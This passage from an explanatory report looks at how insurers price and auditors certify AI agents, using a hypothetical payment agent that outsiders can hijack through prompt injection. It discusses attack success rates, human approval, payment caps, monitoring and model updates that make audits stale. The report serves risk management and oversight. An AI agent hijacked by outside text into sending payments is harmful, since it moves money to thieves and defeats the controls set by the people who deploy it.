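Kenneally reviewed 357 publicly reported incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026, drawn from sources such as the AI Incident Database. She recorded the type and severity of each, then judged whether a standard control against breaches would plausibly have interrupted the harm or materially reduced it. She considered controls such as multi-factor authentication, software patches and tools that detect malicious activity on devices. She found that no control applied to 329 of the incidents and that controls would have partly helped with the other 28.

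The 92% figure is arithmetically correct (329 of 357), but it depends heavily on which incidents get into public databases. In the database that RAND used, 84% of incidents concerned misinformation and deepfakes. Patching a company's servers doesn't stop a stranger from making a deepfake. If Kenneally's sample had the same mix, and standard controls never helped with those incidents, about 57 incidents would be of other kinds, and standard controls would have partly helped in 28 of them, or about half.

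The finding also results partly from the method. A lawyer who files a citation that a chatbot invented has caused an AI incident without any breach, so controls against breaches couldn't have prevented it. Pain and Romanosky cite an estimate that simple measures such as MFA could have prevented more than 94% of data breaches in 2024. The two figures are compatible because they describe different kinds of events.

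Kenneally also had to imagine, for each judgement, what would have happened with a control in place. Her company aims to sell underwriters evidence about AI risks. An independent second coder would make the figure more convincing.

She is right on the narrower point she made to Hinton, that none of these tools can establish that an authorized AI decision is accurate or within the AI's authority. MFA would not stop the payment agent from using its own valid login to pay a thief. But insurers already ask about a second approval for large transfers, which does address the problem. The 92% figure is a good reason to add questions about what an agent may do, but not to drop the old ones.

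### Travelers v. International Control Services

In March 2022, Dennis Espinoza, president of the Illinois electronics manufacturer International Control Services (ICS), signed an application for cyber insurance and a statement about the company's use of multi-factor authentication (MFA). Travelers issued a $1 million policy that began on 4 April. Attackers hit ICS with ransomware in May.

Travelers then sued to rescind the policy. According to Reed Smith (2022), Travelers alleged that ICS had said it required MFA for email, remote access, servers and other systems, but used it only on its firewall. The attackers targeted a server without MFA. Travelers argued that it would never have issued the policy had it known how ICS actually used MFA.

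The two sides settled within weeks. On 26 August they jointly asked the court to declare the policy "null and void, from its inception", Insurance Journal (2022) reported. They agreed that it would cover no past, present or future claims. The court entered the order on 30 August, according to the National Law Review.

The case is weak as a precedent because no judge decided whether ICS had misrepresented anything. But ICS lost the whole policy, not just its claim for one attack. If Ruiz gave a false answer about the payment agent, her company could likewise lose its cover for an unrelated ransomware attack.

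The obvious equivalent for AI is a company that describes human oversight it doesn't practise. Companies will be tempted to do this because oversight costs money and they often buy agents to reduce it. Phil Dawson of the AI insurer Armilla told TPI Media Group that the "whole intent" of advanced AI is to substantially replace human oversight in decisions.

Suppose Ruiz tells an insurer that a person approves every payment above $4,000, but a manager has quietly raised the threshold to $10,000. Her answer is false in the same way that Travelers said ICS's was. Even if she didn't know, in many US states the insurer can rescind the policy over an innocent mistake if the truth would have changed its decision. Other states require more, such as an intent to deceive. UK law is more flexible about honest mistakes. For example, if the insurer would have charged twice the premium, it can pay half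 the claim.

The outcome is less clear when reviewers approve payments without looking at them. "A person approves every large payment" would still be literally true, but At-Bay asks whether employees have "authorized and verified" a transfer, and these reviewers haven't verified it.

An answer can also be true when Ruiz signs but false by the time of the theft. At-Bay requires applicants to report changes before the policy begins. Admiral Insurance requires policyholders to report material changes to their operations during the policy, and removing the approval step could well count as a material change.

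Ruiz can protect the company by giving a more exact answer: "A person approves each payment above $4,000. In November 2026, reviewers missed 5 of 100 dummy frauds." This sounds worse than a plain yes, but it is much harder for an insurer to call false after a theft.

She should also ask which of her answers the insurer will treat as conditions. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, a July 2026 checklist for brokers, suggests asking whether the controls that insurers expect are "implicit conditions of cover" and whether a cyber policy responds to prompt injection. Chubb doesn't present these questions as part of an application.

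### Answering from the exception register

The company's exception register already contains much of what an underwriter might ask.

| Group | Register field | Entry for the payment agent | What the company should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Number; shared parts | EX-014, one of 20 similar agents | Agents with no accepted risk, which aren't in the register |
| Permissions | Shared parts | Same payment login as 19 other agents | A list of the agent's tools and data |
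| Controls before high-impact actions | Controls relied on | Human approval above $4,000; $4,000 cap on unapproved payments to new accounts | The date of the last test |
| Monitoring | Early review | Review after an incident or a worse test result | Who reads the agent's logs, and how often |
| Vendors | Reason; shared parts | No model on sale removes the flaw; 20 agents use the same one | The vendor and the model version |
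| Human oversight | Controls relied on; risk owner | Human approval; Ana Ruiz | How many dummy frauds reviewers missed |

At-Bay asks whether the applicant knows of any fact or circumstance that "reasonably could give rise to" a loss under the policy. This question doesn't mention AI, but it is the hardest one for Ruiz because she has signed a memo that predicts one theft a year. Read literally, the question requires a yes from any company that uses email, and an underwriter probably wants to hear about specific incidents. But an insurer that later found the memo could rely on the literal wording. Philadelphia Insurance Companies asks only about what certain senior people know, including the chief financial officer. That limit wouldn't help Ruiz if her post counts as chief financial officer.

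Showing the insurer the memo is still the safest course, but doing so makes the memo part of At-Bay's application. The company then has to ensure that the memo's description of each control stays accurate until the policy begins.

### Questions that no form seems to include

None of the At-Bay, Philadelphia and Admiral forms includes these questions, although the answers would reveal a lot about the payment agent:

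1. Can text from outsiders reach an agent that can make payments?
2. How many test attacks has the company run against the agent, and how many succeeded?
3. How many dummy frauds did human reviewers miss?
4. Has the vendor changed the model since those tests?
5. Do several agents share a model or a login?
6. Who accepted the remaining risk, and when does that acceptance end?

The second question could sort applicants well. Suppose again that half of all agents never yield to an attack and the other half, the weak ones, yield to 4% of attacks. If every applicant ran 50 test attacks on its agent, about 87% of the weak agents would fail at least once. About 11.5% of the agents with a clean result would be weak, compared with 50% of all agents before the test.

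An applicant could undermine this by choosing easy attacks, so the insurer would have to specify the attacks or run them itself. Armilla partly takes the second approach. In Reuters' *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure* (2025), Armilla's founder said the company can estimate the probability that a model will fail. Testing only the model would leave out the payment agent's reviewers and cap, which determine most of the cost of a hijack.

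Testudo, at the other extreme, can quote within an hour using only broad facts about the applicant's business, its AI application and the provider of its model, its co-founder told S&P Global. That may be reasonable for Testudo, which covers claims by other people, not money stolen from the insured company. But two companies using the same model for the same task could give identical answers even if one had attentive reviewers and the other had none.

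Forms can also miss small losses. At-Bay asks about incidents and losses above $10,000 in the past three years. The payment company's controls hold most thefts to $4,000, so if the threshold applies to each theft separately, the company could suffer one every year without having to report any. Ruiz should disclose them anyway, because they would be the best evidence of how often attacks on the agent succeed.

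## How cover for AI agents is priced

Once an underwriter has read Ana Ruiz's answers, the insurer still has to set a price. The basic formula is

premium = expected loss ÷ (1 − *e*) + capital charge,

where *e* is the share of the premium that goes to expenses and profit. The capital charge pays investors for money the insurer must keep available in case claims far exceed the average.

If the payment company's controls are in place and reviewers catch every large fraud, hijacks cost $4,000 a year on average. If expenses and profit take 35% of the premium, the premium before any capital charge is $4,000 ÷ 0.65, or about $6,150.

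That figure assumes that 2% of attacks succeed. Suppose the insurer sees a one-in-ten chance that the true rate is 20%, which would mean ten thefts a year and $40,000 of losses. The expected loss becomes

0.9 × $4,000 + 0.1 × $40,000 = $7,600,

and the premium rises to about $11,700. Nearly half of that price comes from a possibility the insurer itself considers unlikely.

The insurer has reason to doubt the 2% the company measured in its test of 500 attacks, because real thieves may use better attacks than the testers did. Different tests of Claude Fable 5.1 measured attack success rates of 0.1% and 12.80%. At those rates, the same cover would cost about $310 and $39,400, respectively.

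The capital charge depends on whether the insurer's customers share the weakness. If 1,000 firms use the same model and the true rate is 20%, the insurer needs $32,400 per firm beyond the claims it expected. If investors want 10% a year on that money, the insurer adds $3,240 to each premium, bringing it to about $14,900. If each firm instead had an independent one-in-ten chance of a weak agent, the insurer would need about $1,100 per firm and the charge would be about $110.

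Cover for every theft is therefore a poor purchase for this company. It would pay $14,900 to avoid losses that it estimates at $4,000 and could easily survive.

### Deductibles, limits and sublimits

Buyers can pay less by insuring only part of the loss. A deductible is the part the buyer pays, and a limit is the most the insurer will pay. A sublimit is a lower limit for one kind of loss, such as $100,000 for fraudulent transfers within a $1 million cyber policy. Insurers often use sublimits when they add AI cover to an existing policy, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026).

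The table prices three versions of the company's cover, using the same illustrative figures.

| What the insurer pays | Premium if the rate is certainly 2% | Premium with a one-in-ten chance of 20% | With capital charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every theft | $6,150 | $11,700 | $14,900 |
| Losses above the first $12,000 a year | $130 | $4,430 | $6,940 |
| The same, up to $20,000 a year | $130 | $2,970 | $4,630 |

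The deductible lowers the premium, but it also makes the premium depend almost entirely on uncertainty about how often attacks succeed. If 2% succeed, the company will rarely suffer a fourth theft in a year and the insurer expects to pay almost nothing, but if 20% succeed, a fourth theft is nearly certain. About 97% of the $4,430 premium therefore comes from the chance that the estimated success rate is wrong.

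The limit then cuts the full price by a third, because the insurer knows it will never pay more than $20,000 a year for any customer. This makes low limits attractive to an insurer entering a market it doesn't understand. They are less useful to buyers, who mostly need insurance for the worst years.

### Testing in place of a claims history

Insurers usually estimate expected losses from past claims, but they have few claims for AI agents. Trout and colleagues propose building the estimate from three numbers: the cost of an incident, its probability per unit of use, and the amount of use. The insurer then adjusts for the system's design, the customer's industry and the risk of correlated losses. For the payment agent, an incident costs $4,000, each attack has a 2% chance of causing one, and there are 50 attacks a year. Multiplying these again gives an expected loss of $4,000 a year.

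Each number has a possible source:

- The insurer can often estimate costs from incidents without AI. A leaked customer file costs much the same whether an agent or an employee leaked it.
- Performance evaluations, which test a system on the work it will actually do, give a rough probability of failure.
- Red teaming, in which testers try to break the system, indicates how bad a failure could be.
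- Counts of requests to the model measure use better than a company's revenue does.

This approach has an advantage over using old claims, which describe models that companies may no longer use. But its split between performance evaluations and red teaming doesn't suit prompt injection. The payment software already caps the loss from each theft, so the insurer mainly needs to know how often attacks succeed. Ordinary performance evaluations can't measure that, because thieves choose their attacks. Red teaming would have to supply the probability as well, and its results vary enormously with the attacker's skill.

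A perfect test wouldn't reduce the average premium either. Before the test, every firm in the example pays $11,700. Afterwards, the nine in ten with strong agents pay $6,150 and the rest are quoted about $61,500, which still averages $11,700. The test is useful because firms with weak agents can then fix them or switch them off.

Charging a fixed price per request can also make premiums rise much faster than incidents. In an analysis included in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the insurance firm AIUC estimates that AI incidents grew by about 100% a year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. The incident index behind these figures is only a rough guide because it combines actual harms with lawsuits and thwarted misuse, and has just three annual data points.

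Some proposals would price risk in much finer detail. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measures risk for each combination of customer, task and trace (the record of what the agent did). An insurer could then charge more for a payment to a new supplier than for a routine one. According to Insurance Business's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that raised $10 million in October, plans to monitor customers' agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. Monitoring would give the insurer better information than a questionnaire, but one flaw in it could expose all of Harbor's customers at once.

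### Munich Re's performance guarantees

Munich Re's aiSure, offered since 2018, is the longest-running example of AI insurance priced from tests. It pays when a model makes more errors than expected in daily use, and the reinsurer describes it as suited to frequent, inexpensive failures.

Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) describe two kinds of insurance against AI underperformance. In one, an AI vendor promises its customers a level of performance and insures itself against the penalties for missing it. In the other, a company that uses AI insures its own losses from specified kinds of underperformance. Guarantees have included 99.9% performance in preventing credit card fraud, according to the podcast Data Science Conversations.

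Munich Re sets a price by estimating the probability distribution of a measure of the model's performance, its executive Michael Berger told Emerj. It also assesses how the client built the model and whether the tests were statistically sound. The guarantee applies only to agreed uses.

A simplified example shows why the size of the test matters. Suppose a vendor promises that the payment agent will read at least 99% of next year's 10,000 invoices correctly, and the insurer pays $50,000 if it doesn't. In testing, the agent misread 0.8% of invoices.

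| Invoices tested | Chance of missing the target | Premium before capital charge |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 18% | $13,800 |
| 20,000 | 3% | $2,600 |

The larger test leaves less doubt about the true error rate, so the guarantee costs much less. Both prices rest on the assumption that next year's invoices will resemble the tested ones. If suppliers adopted new invoice formats and the true error rate rose to 1.2%, the chance of a payout would be about 97%, however many invoices the vendor had tested. The actuarial slides treat such changes in the data as a central problem.

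This method works much better for misread invoices than for hijacked agents. A thief who finds one effective attack will keep using it, and the error rate in last year's test won't show how often he succeeds.

### Expert judgement

When tests can't settle the question, insurers rely on judgement. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that this can work surprisingly well. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers with very little data estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years. Trout says their estimate was within the right order of magnitude, while a government estimate of one per 20,000 was not.

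The example is encouraging, but an estimate can have the right order of magnitude and still be several times too low. If the payment agent's true loss were five times the estimate, the premium should be about $30,800 instead of $6,150. Reactors also change slowly, whereas a vendor can replace a model between renewals. But Trout points out that an insurer can attack a live AI system cheaply, which nobody could do with a reactor.

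### Published limits, premiums and claims

Insurers publish their coverage limits more readily than their prices. CSIS gives a range of limits for specialist AI cover, from $25 million at Armilla to $50 million at AIUC. Mosaic, working with Munich Re, offers up to €15 million for defined failures of AI performance, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurer rolls out cover for AI lapses*. This product is for AI developers and vendors, as Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* explains, so the payment company couldn't buy it to protect its own bank account.

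These limits easily cover thefts of $4,000 but are very low for large AI developers. According to CSIS, OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million in cover, and Anthropic is paying a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest corporate deployments will need limits 10 to 100 times higher than those now on offer. They call current products expensive and often narrow. The broker Aon also says capacity is limited, according to TechInformed.

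No insurer seems to have published a premium or rate table for covering AI agents, and there appear to be no public figures on how rates have changed or how many claims insurers have paid. Insurance Business reports that in a 2026 Gallagher survey, one in five insurance professionals said their policyholders had already suffered losses linked to AI. But those losses weren't necessarily paid claims, and the survey doesn't give a frequency that an insurer could use in the formula.

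The broker Lockton expects insurers to treat autonomous transactions differently. In November, it warned that human safeguards are becoming less effective and that this could change underwriting and pricing (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*). The payment company would probably pay a higher premium if an insurer lost confidence in its reviewers.

Without published prices, Ruiz can't tell whether a quote is high because her agent is risky or because the insurer's margin is large. The 35% used here is an assumption. Trout and colleagues report that the most successful quarter of US cyber insurers paid an average of 29% of premiums in claims over several years. At that ratio, cover for an expected loss of $4,000 would cost about $13,800. Ruiz could ask competing insurers what loss they expect from her agent and compare their answers with her own estimate.

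Trout and colleagues want regulators to make insurers report AI policies, premiums and claims separately, as US regulators already require for cyber insurance. This could make the market easier to judge.

### The claim that over 90% of exposure is silent

Trout and colleagues write in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover, which insurers haven't priced at all. This figure, the paper's best-known, comes from an Aon fact sheet, though newspapers and trade sites reported it as a finding of the study. The passage that gives the figure doesn't explain how it was calculated.

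The number is hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated. Exposure could mean the policies' total limits, insurers' expected losses, or the number of customers using agents. The same passage calls the exposure "invisible" and quotes a warning that insurers have no data on it. If that is true, nobody could have measured the silent share precisely.

The general claim is still plausible, because millions of businesses have ordinary policies that don't mention AI, while few have bought specialist cover. But "unpriced" is slightly overstated. An insurer that covers payment fraud has charged something for the risk of a fraudulent invoice, even if it never considered that an AI agent might read the invoice.

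AIUC also has a commercial interest in the claim. It set out to build the "insurance, audit, and certification infrastructure" for AI agents (Fortune, 2025). It sells cover and maintains AIUC-1, a standard for certifying agents, so it gains if companies distrust their existing policies. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry called the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani replied that businesses can't adopt AI unless they know someone has quantified and managed the risk.

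The study has more than 30 authors, including people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Aon and the insurer QBE, which suggests that the concern extends beyond one start-up. It states that they don't necessarily endorse every claim. Three of them, including the lead author, Cristian Trout, work for AIUC, and the study discloses this conflict where it compares AIUC-1 with rival standards.

AIUC also estimates that about $200 billion of US economic output over ten years depends on insurers doing their part. It scaled an International Monetary Fund forecast of AI's benefits by small changes in a national "preparedness" score. This estimate deserves more suspicion because AIUC chose those changes itself, and nothing in the calculation measures what insurance does.

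### Whether insurance can regulate AI

Insurers can use prices and conditions to make customers safer, which is why some scholars call them private regulators. For example, CSIS notes that fire insurance underwriters founded the US body that writes model fire codes. In the 1980s, after premiums rose, malpractice insurers and American anaesthetists began pooling data on claims and used it to improve practice. Trout and colleagues report that deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and that doctors who adopted the new practices received discounts of 15–25%. Medicine was also improving in other ways, so the fall in deaths was not entirely due to insurers.

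Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, offers a framework for predicting when this will happen. It has two steps:

1. Ask whether companies already take too little care. They may do so because they couldn't pay for the damage they might cause, because they are racing competitors, or because they underestimate rare disasters.
2. Ask whether insurers can correct this. The answer depends on the type of risk, customer and insurer, and on how insurers compete.

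Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent it outweigh moral hazard. Trout finds the most potential for this in catastrophes that harm people other than customers, and much less in small risks.

On this view, insurance would do little to make the company more careful about the payment agent's $4,000 thefts, because the company already loses its own money when it is careless. Insurance could do more about the suppliers' losses, which the company may not have to pay for. If a policy covered those losses and its premium reflected them, the company would have a reason to keep the agent from seeing supplier records.

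A premium discount for human approval of large payments has to be large before it changes the company's behaviour. Without approval, the company's expected loss is $40,000 and full cover would cost about $61,500 before any capital charge. Approval costs $30,000 a year. An insurer that priced the reduction in risk accurately would cut the premium by $55,400, so the company would keep its reviewers. A 25% discount would save it only $15,400, and it would do better to dismiss them. The discount has to reach about 49% to pay for the reviewers. Trout and colleagues report maximum discounts of 25% for good security in cyber insurance and about 40% for safety in nuclear insurance. The insurer can avoid the problem by requiring approval as a condition of cover, provided it checks that the company complies.

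Competition makes both approaches harder. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that encourage safety. An insurer that demands tests and reviewers may lose customers to one that asks a few questions and quotes the same day. The lax insurer will eventually pay more claims, but if losses are rare, it may not find this out for years. Trout and colleagues share part of this worry, warning of a "race to the bottom" and noting that no single insurer has much reason to pay for shared incident data or safety research.

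Trout replied in 2026 that even crude prices can help, because premiums that rise with the amount of AI a company uses discourage excessive use. That is true, but such premiums would also penalise a company whose agent makes many payments safely. They would encourage the company to use its agent less, but not to hire better reviewers.

The evidence on whether cyber insurance makes customers safer is mixed. Trout and colleagues cite a German survey in which insured companies' losses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. They also argue that the most profitable cyber insurers succeed partly by making customers safer. But companies that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with, and a group of insurers chosen for their high profits will include some that were lucky.

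CSIS thinks insurers are currently regulating AI in the wrong way, by withdrawing cover instead of setting conditions for it. More than 60 US property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. An exclusion gives a company no guidance on which safeguards to adopt, and it applies equally to careful and careless companies. There are exceptions, such as Beazley, whose underwriters ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover.

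CSIS goes too far, however, when it suggests that losing insurance is much like a ban for perhaps most businesses. The payment company could keep its agent running without cover, since it can afford the expected thefts. Losing cover matters most when someone else requires it. For example, a firm that sells payment agents to banks may lose its customers if it can't show them a policy.

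## What auditors and certificates vouch for

A bank that asks the payment company for proof of insurance may also ask for an audit report or a certificate. Both are forms of assurance, an independent party's opinion on whether a system or process meets set criteria. Ana Ruiz could buy assurance for her own agent or rely on reports her software vendors have bought, but in either case she needs to know what the opinion covers.

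| What the auditor vouches for | Payment agent example | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A process exists | Software sends payments above $4,000 to a person | Documents and settings on one day |
| Controls operated over a period | A person approved every large payment from January to June | A sample of past payments |
| The risk is below a level | The chance of losing more than $25,000 in a year is under 5% | Test attacks and dummy frauds |

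Audit reports and certificates mostly cover processes and controls, and a good result is weak evidence about the level of risk. Suppose an auditor picks 25 large payments and finds a recorded approval for each. The auditor would find the same thing whether reviewers miss 5% or 86.4% of large frauds, because a careless reviewer leaves the same record as a careful one. But the company's expected loss would be six times as high at the 86.4% miss rate.

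The sample is limited evidence even about the control. All 25 sampled payments had been approved, but at 95% confidence, up to 11% of large payments could still have gone out without approval.

### How a SOC 2 report treats known flaws

SOC 2 is a widely used report on a software vendor's controls. An accounting firm examines the vendor against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a single date. In METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), the auditor found the nonprofit's controls suitably designed as of 1 August 2025 but gave no opinion on whether they worked in practice. A Type 2 report covers how controls operated over a period.

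The vendor decides much of what the auditor examines. It describes its own system, lists its controls and chooses which of five categories the audit covers: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The two Type 2 reports discussed here cover only security. For a payment agent, processing integrity may matter more, since it concerns whether a system handles data completely and accurately.

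QuesTek Innovations' *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 2)* (2025) illustrates how auditors handle flaws a vendor knows about but hasn't fixed. QuesTek, which sells software for designing materials, had committed to fixing serious vulnerabilities by set deadlines. Its auditor found that it had missed the deadline for all three high-severity flaws from a penetration test and all 24 from vulnerability scans. Auditors call such failures exceptions, and these led to a qualified opinion, in which the auditor approves the controls "except for" stated problems.

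Many exceptions don't lead to a qualified opinion. Moschella, a risk adviser at the accounting firm Keiter, notes that reports with clean opinions commonly contain findings, so a customer has to read the test results too.

Managers can respond to exceptions at the end of the report, but the auditor doesn't check their responses. QuesTek's managers explained that an outside firm had reported the scan findings and that QuesTek had never asked that firm to make the changes. For the penetration-test flaws, they suggested adding a clause to their service agreements to cover fixes that take longer than three days, including cases where no fix exists yet.

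That suggestion matters for prompt injection, because a SOC 2 auditor largely holds a vendor to its own commitments. A vendor that lists prompt injection as a serious flaw and promises to fix all such flaws within 30 days will get an exception every year. If it instead promises to "fix or formally accept" them within 30 days, it can get a clean opinion with the same flaw. The second promise is more honest, but the clean opinion doesn't mean the flaw is smaller.

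The criteria auditors use also date from 2017, with guidance revised in 2022, before companies let language models make payments. The AICPA has proposed an update and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). It has also proposed new rules for how vendors describe their systems (O'Bannon, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that standard SOC 1 reports, which cover controls that affect customers' financial statements, may not address all the risks of agents built into accounting software.

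### Controls left to the customer

A clean SOC 2 opinion usually depends on other organizations' controls that the auditor did not examine. Mango Practice (2026), which sells practice-management software to accountants, received a clean opinion for the year to November 2025. The auditor concluded that Mango's controls had worked, provided that its customers and its two cloud hosts had also run certain controls of their own.

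Auditors call the controls left to customers "complementary user entity controls." SOC 2 reports contain 8.9 of them on average, according to a 2024 benchmark study described in Mondaq's *The Evolution of SOC Reporting*. Contracts don't always state them, as Wolf & Company's *Understanding Complementary User Entity Controls* notes, so a customer may find them only in the report.

These controls can pass a residual risk to a customer who never agreed to take it. Suppose a vendor sells a payment agent, and the vendor's SOC 2 report assumes that customers confirm changes to bank details by telephone. A customer files the report without reading that page, and nobody makes the calls. A thief then changes a supplier's account number and collects $40,000. The auditor's opinion is still correct because it was conditional on a check that the customer didn't make.

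Ruiz should therefore go through the list and give each control an owner. If the company can't run one of them, it should record that in its exception register. Deloitte (2025) advises readers of these reports to check whether they have identified all the customer controls, and whether the auditor tested any repairs the vendor described.

Mango's auditor didn't evaluate the controls at Mango's cloud hosts, Amazon and Google, which is normal practice. A vendor whose agent runs on a rented language model can exclude the model's developer from its audit in the same way. The report would then leave out the one component that has the unfixable flaw.

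### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires on residual risk

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and reviews an organization uses to govern its AI. It deals with risk acceptance more directly than SOC 2 does. Clause 6.1.3 requires an organization to choose how to treat its AI risks and to have designated managers approve both the treatment plan and the residual risks.

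Ruiz's signed memo is roughly what a certifier would want to see. But the organization sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, and the certifier checks whether it applied them. The standard sets no maximum, so a competitor that tolerated $500,000 a year in payment fraud, 20 times the payment company's limit, could hold the same certificate, though a certifier might question the number.

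A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. A companion standard, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (iTeh Standards), covers the certifiers' own competence, impartiality, conflicts of interest, and liability and financing. Accounting firms have entered this market alongside traditional certifiers. Aprio, a US firm, gained accreditation in July to certify organizations against the AI management standard (O'Bannon, 2026, *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*).

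### What AIUC-1 tests

AIUC-1 comes closer to the actual risk, because it applies to a particular agent and includes attacks on it. AIUC, the start-up that also insures agents, launched it in 2025. The July 2026 text, which AIUC attached to its *Response to Consultation* for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, contains 51 active requirements. These are some that matter for the payment agent:

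| Measure | Status in the July 2026 text |
|---|---|
| Test attacks, including prompt injection, every quarter | Expected |
| Outside tests for unauthorized tool use, at least every three months | Expected |
| Transaction caps on what the agent does alone | Expected |
| Human approval of sensitive actions | Optional |
| Records of the agent's full chain of actions | Optional |
| A maximum attack success rate | None stated |

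It is surprising that human approval is optional, since that control removes most of the payment company's expected loss. Leaving it optional can be reasonable, because many agents do nothing that needs approval and tired reviewers add little. Still, a customer can't infer from the certificate that anyone looks at large payments.

A more important gap is that the text doesn't state how many attacks may succeed. It calls for quarterly testing and a process for fixing what the tests find. AIUC may apply a pass mark in its own tests. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a description of a podcast with AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani, claims that an agent either passes thousands of adversarial scans or doesn't. But without a published threshold, a reader can't estimate the expected loss from a pass.

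Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by the first auditing firm authorised to assess against the standard, describes a process that typically takes four to eight weeks:

1. AIUC looks for gaps in the applicant's policies, safeguards and tests.
2. AIUC works with the applicant to close them.
3. AIUC attacks the agent and measures how it performs.
4. The auditor reviews the evidence and determines whether the agent conforms.

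AIUC then issues the certificate and repeats the technical tests each quarter between annual audits. The certificate is meant to help a company get insurance for its AI agent.

More auditors joined during 2026. BSI, the British certifier, audits applicants' operational controls for AIUC-1, and the US accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation on 4 November. The AICPA had partnered with AIUC in October to offer SOC 2 and AIUC-1 as combined assurance for AI agents, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the partners call this the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems.

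BlackLine, whose product is similar to the payment agent, said on 18 November that it was the first agentic platform for financial operations to earn the certificate, according to Bramwell's *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). A customer of a certified vendor still has to find out what the certificate covers. The security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which of its agents to certify. He advises buyers to ask which tools, model versions and data flows the auditor examined, and to request the latest quarterly results.

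AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that certification doesn't guarantee safety, and that the institution using an agent has to decide whether the remaining risk is within its appetite. On this view, Ruiz would still have to sign her memo even with a certificate.

### A model update one week after the audit

Suppose the payment agent passes its AIUC-1 audit, the vendor replaces the model a week later, and a thief then hijacks the agent. The certificate is still on the company's website, but it may no longer be good evidence for the claims that involved the model.

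| Claim at the time of the audit | After the update |
|---|---|
| Software enforces the $4,000 cap | Still supported, because the cap doesn't use the model |
| A person approved each large payment in the audit period | Still true, but only of that period |
| Reviewers miss 5% of dummy frauds | Weaker if they rely on summaries that the model writes |
| 2% of test attacks succeed | No longer supported |
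| The chance of losing over $25,000 in a year is below 5% | No longer supported, because it depends on the 2% |

Quarterly testing shortens the gap but doesn't close it. At the illustrative rate of 50 attacks a year, an agent whose next test is 12 weeks away will face 11 or 12 attacks before then. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 21% if the new model is as resistant as the old one, and about 70% if its attack success rate is 10%.

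In a lawsuit, the certificate would be decent evidence that the company took care up to the day of the update. For the period after the update, a court would look at how the company responded. Under AIUC-1, an organization should require approval for changes such as the choice of model, and test them before deployment. If the company had followed Ruiz's memo and had a person approve every payment until new tests were complete, it would have a strong defence. If it knew about the update and did nothing, the supplier's lawyer could use AIUC-1 against it. The outcome is harder to predict if the vendor gave no notice, because the company can't approve a change it doesn't know about.

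The July requirements don't suspend a certificate when the model changes, but AIUC recommended to the Financial Stability Board that a bank should reassess the affected controls when there is a new model version. AIUC generally prefers targeted reassessment to a complete repeat, which seems right, since a payment cap doesn't need to be re-examined just because the model is new.

Certifiers of other products already distinguish minor changes from major ones. ENISA's *Guidelines on assurance continuity* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives examples of both and of when earlier evaluation work needs repeating. This distinction is harder to apply to rented language models because customers rarely learn how much an update changed. The EU AI Act uses a similar concept, "substantial modification". CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, notes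 that the EU's AI Office is still writing guidelines on it.

### How auditors limit their own liability

Someone who loses money after the update may want to sue the auditor, but auditors word their reports to guard against this. A SOC 2 opinion provides "reasonable assurance", not certainty. Mango's auditor warned that controls may become inadequate when conditions change, and restricted the report to readers who understand its limits, such as customers, business partners and regulators. A supplier who lost $10,000 because a customer's agent leaked an invoice is unlikely to be one of the intended readers.

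The law gives auditors further protection. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that a lender couldn't sue an accounting firm for ordinary negligence in an audit if the two had no contract. Some US states now allow such claims from people the auditor knew would rely on its work. Auditors' contracts with their clients also often cap damages.

Certifiers have similar arrangements. NABCB, an Indian accreditation body, assesses them using its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which requires each certifier to be a legal entity that can be held responsible for its work and to have an enforceable agreement with every client. That agreement doesn't by itself give rights to other people who rely on the certificate.

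Auditors' own insurance may have gaps too. An errors-and-omissions policy with an exclusion as broad as W. R. Berkley's probably wouldn't protect an auditor sued for passing an agent that thieves later hijacked. No one seems to have published how many audit firms' policies exclude AI. A company that hires a small auditor should ask whether its policy does, because a right to sue an uninsured firm may be worth very little.

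### Who pays the auditor

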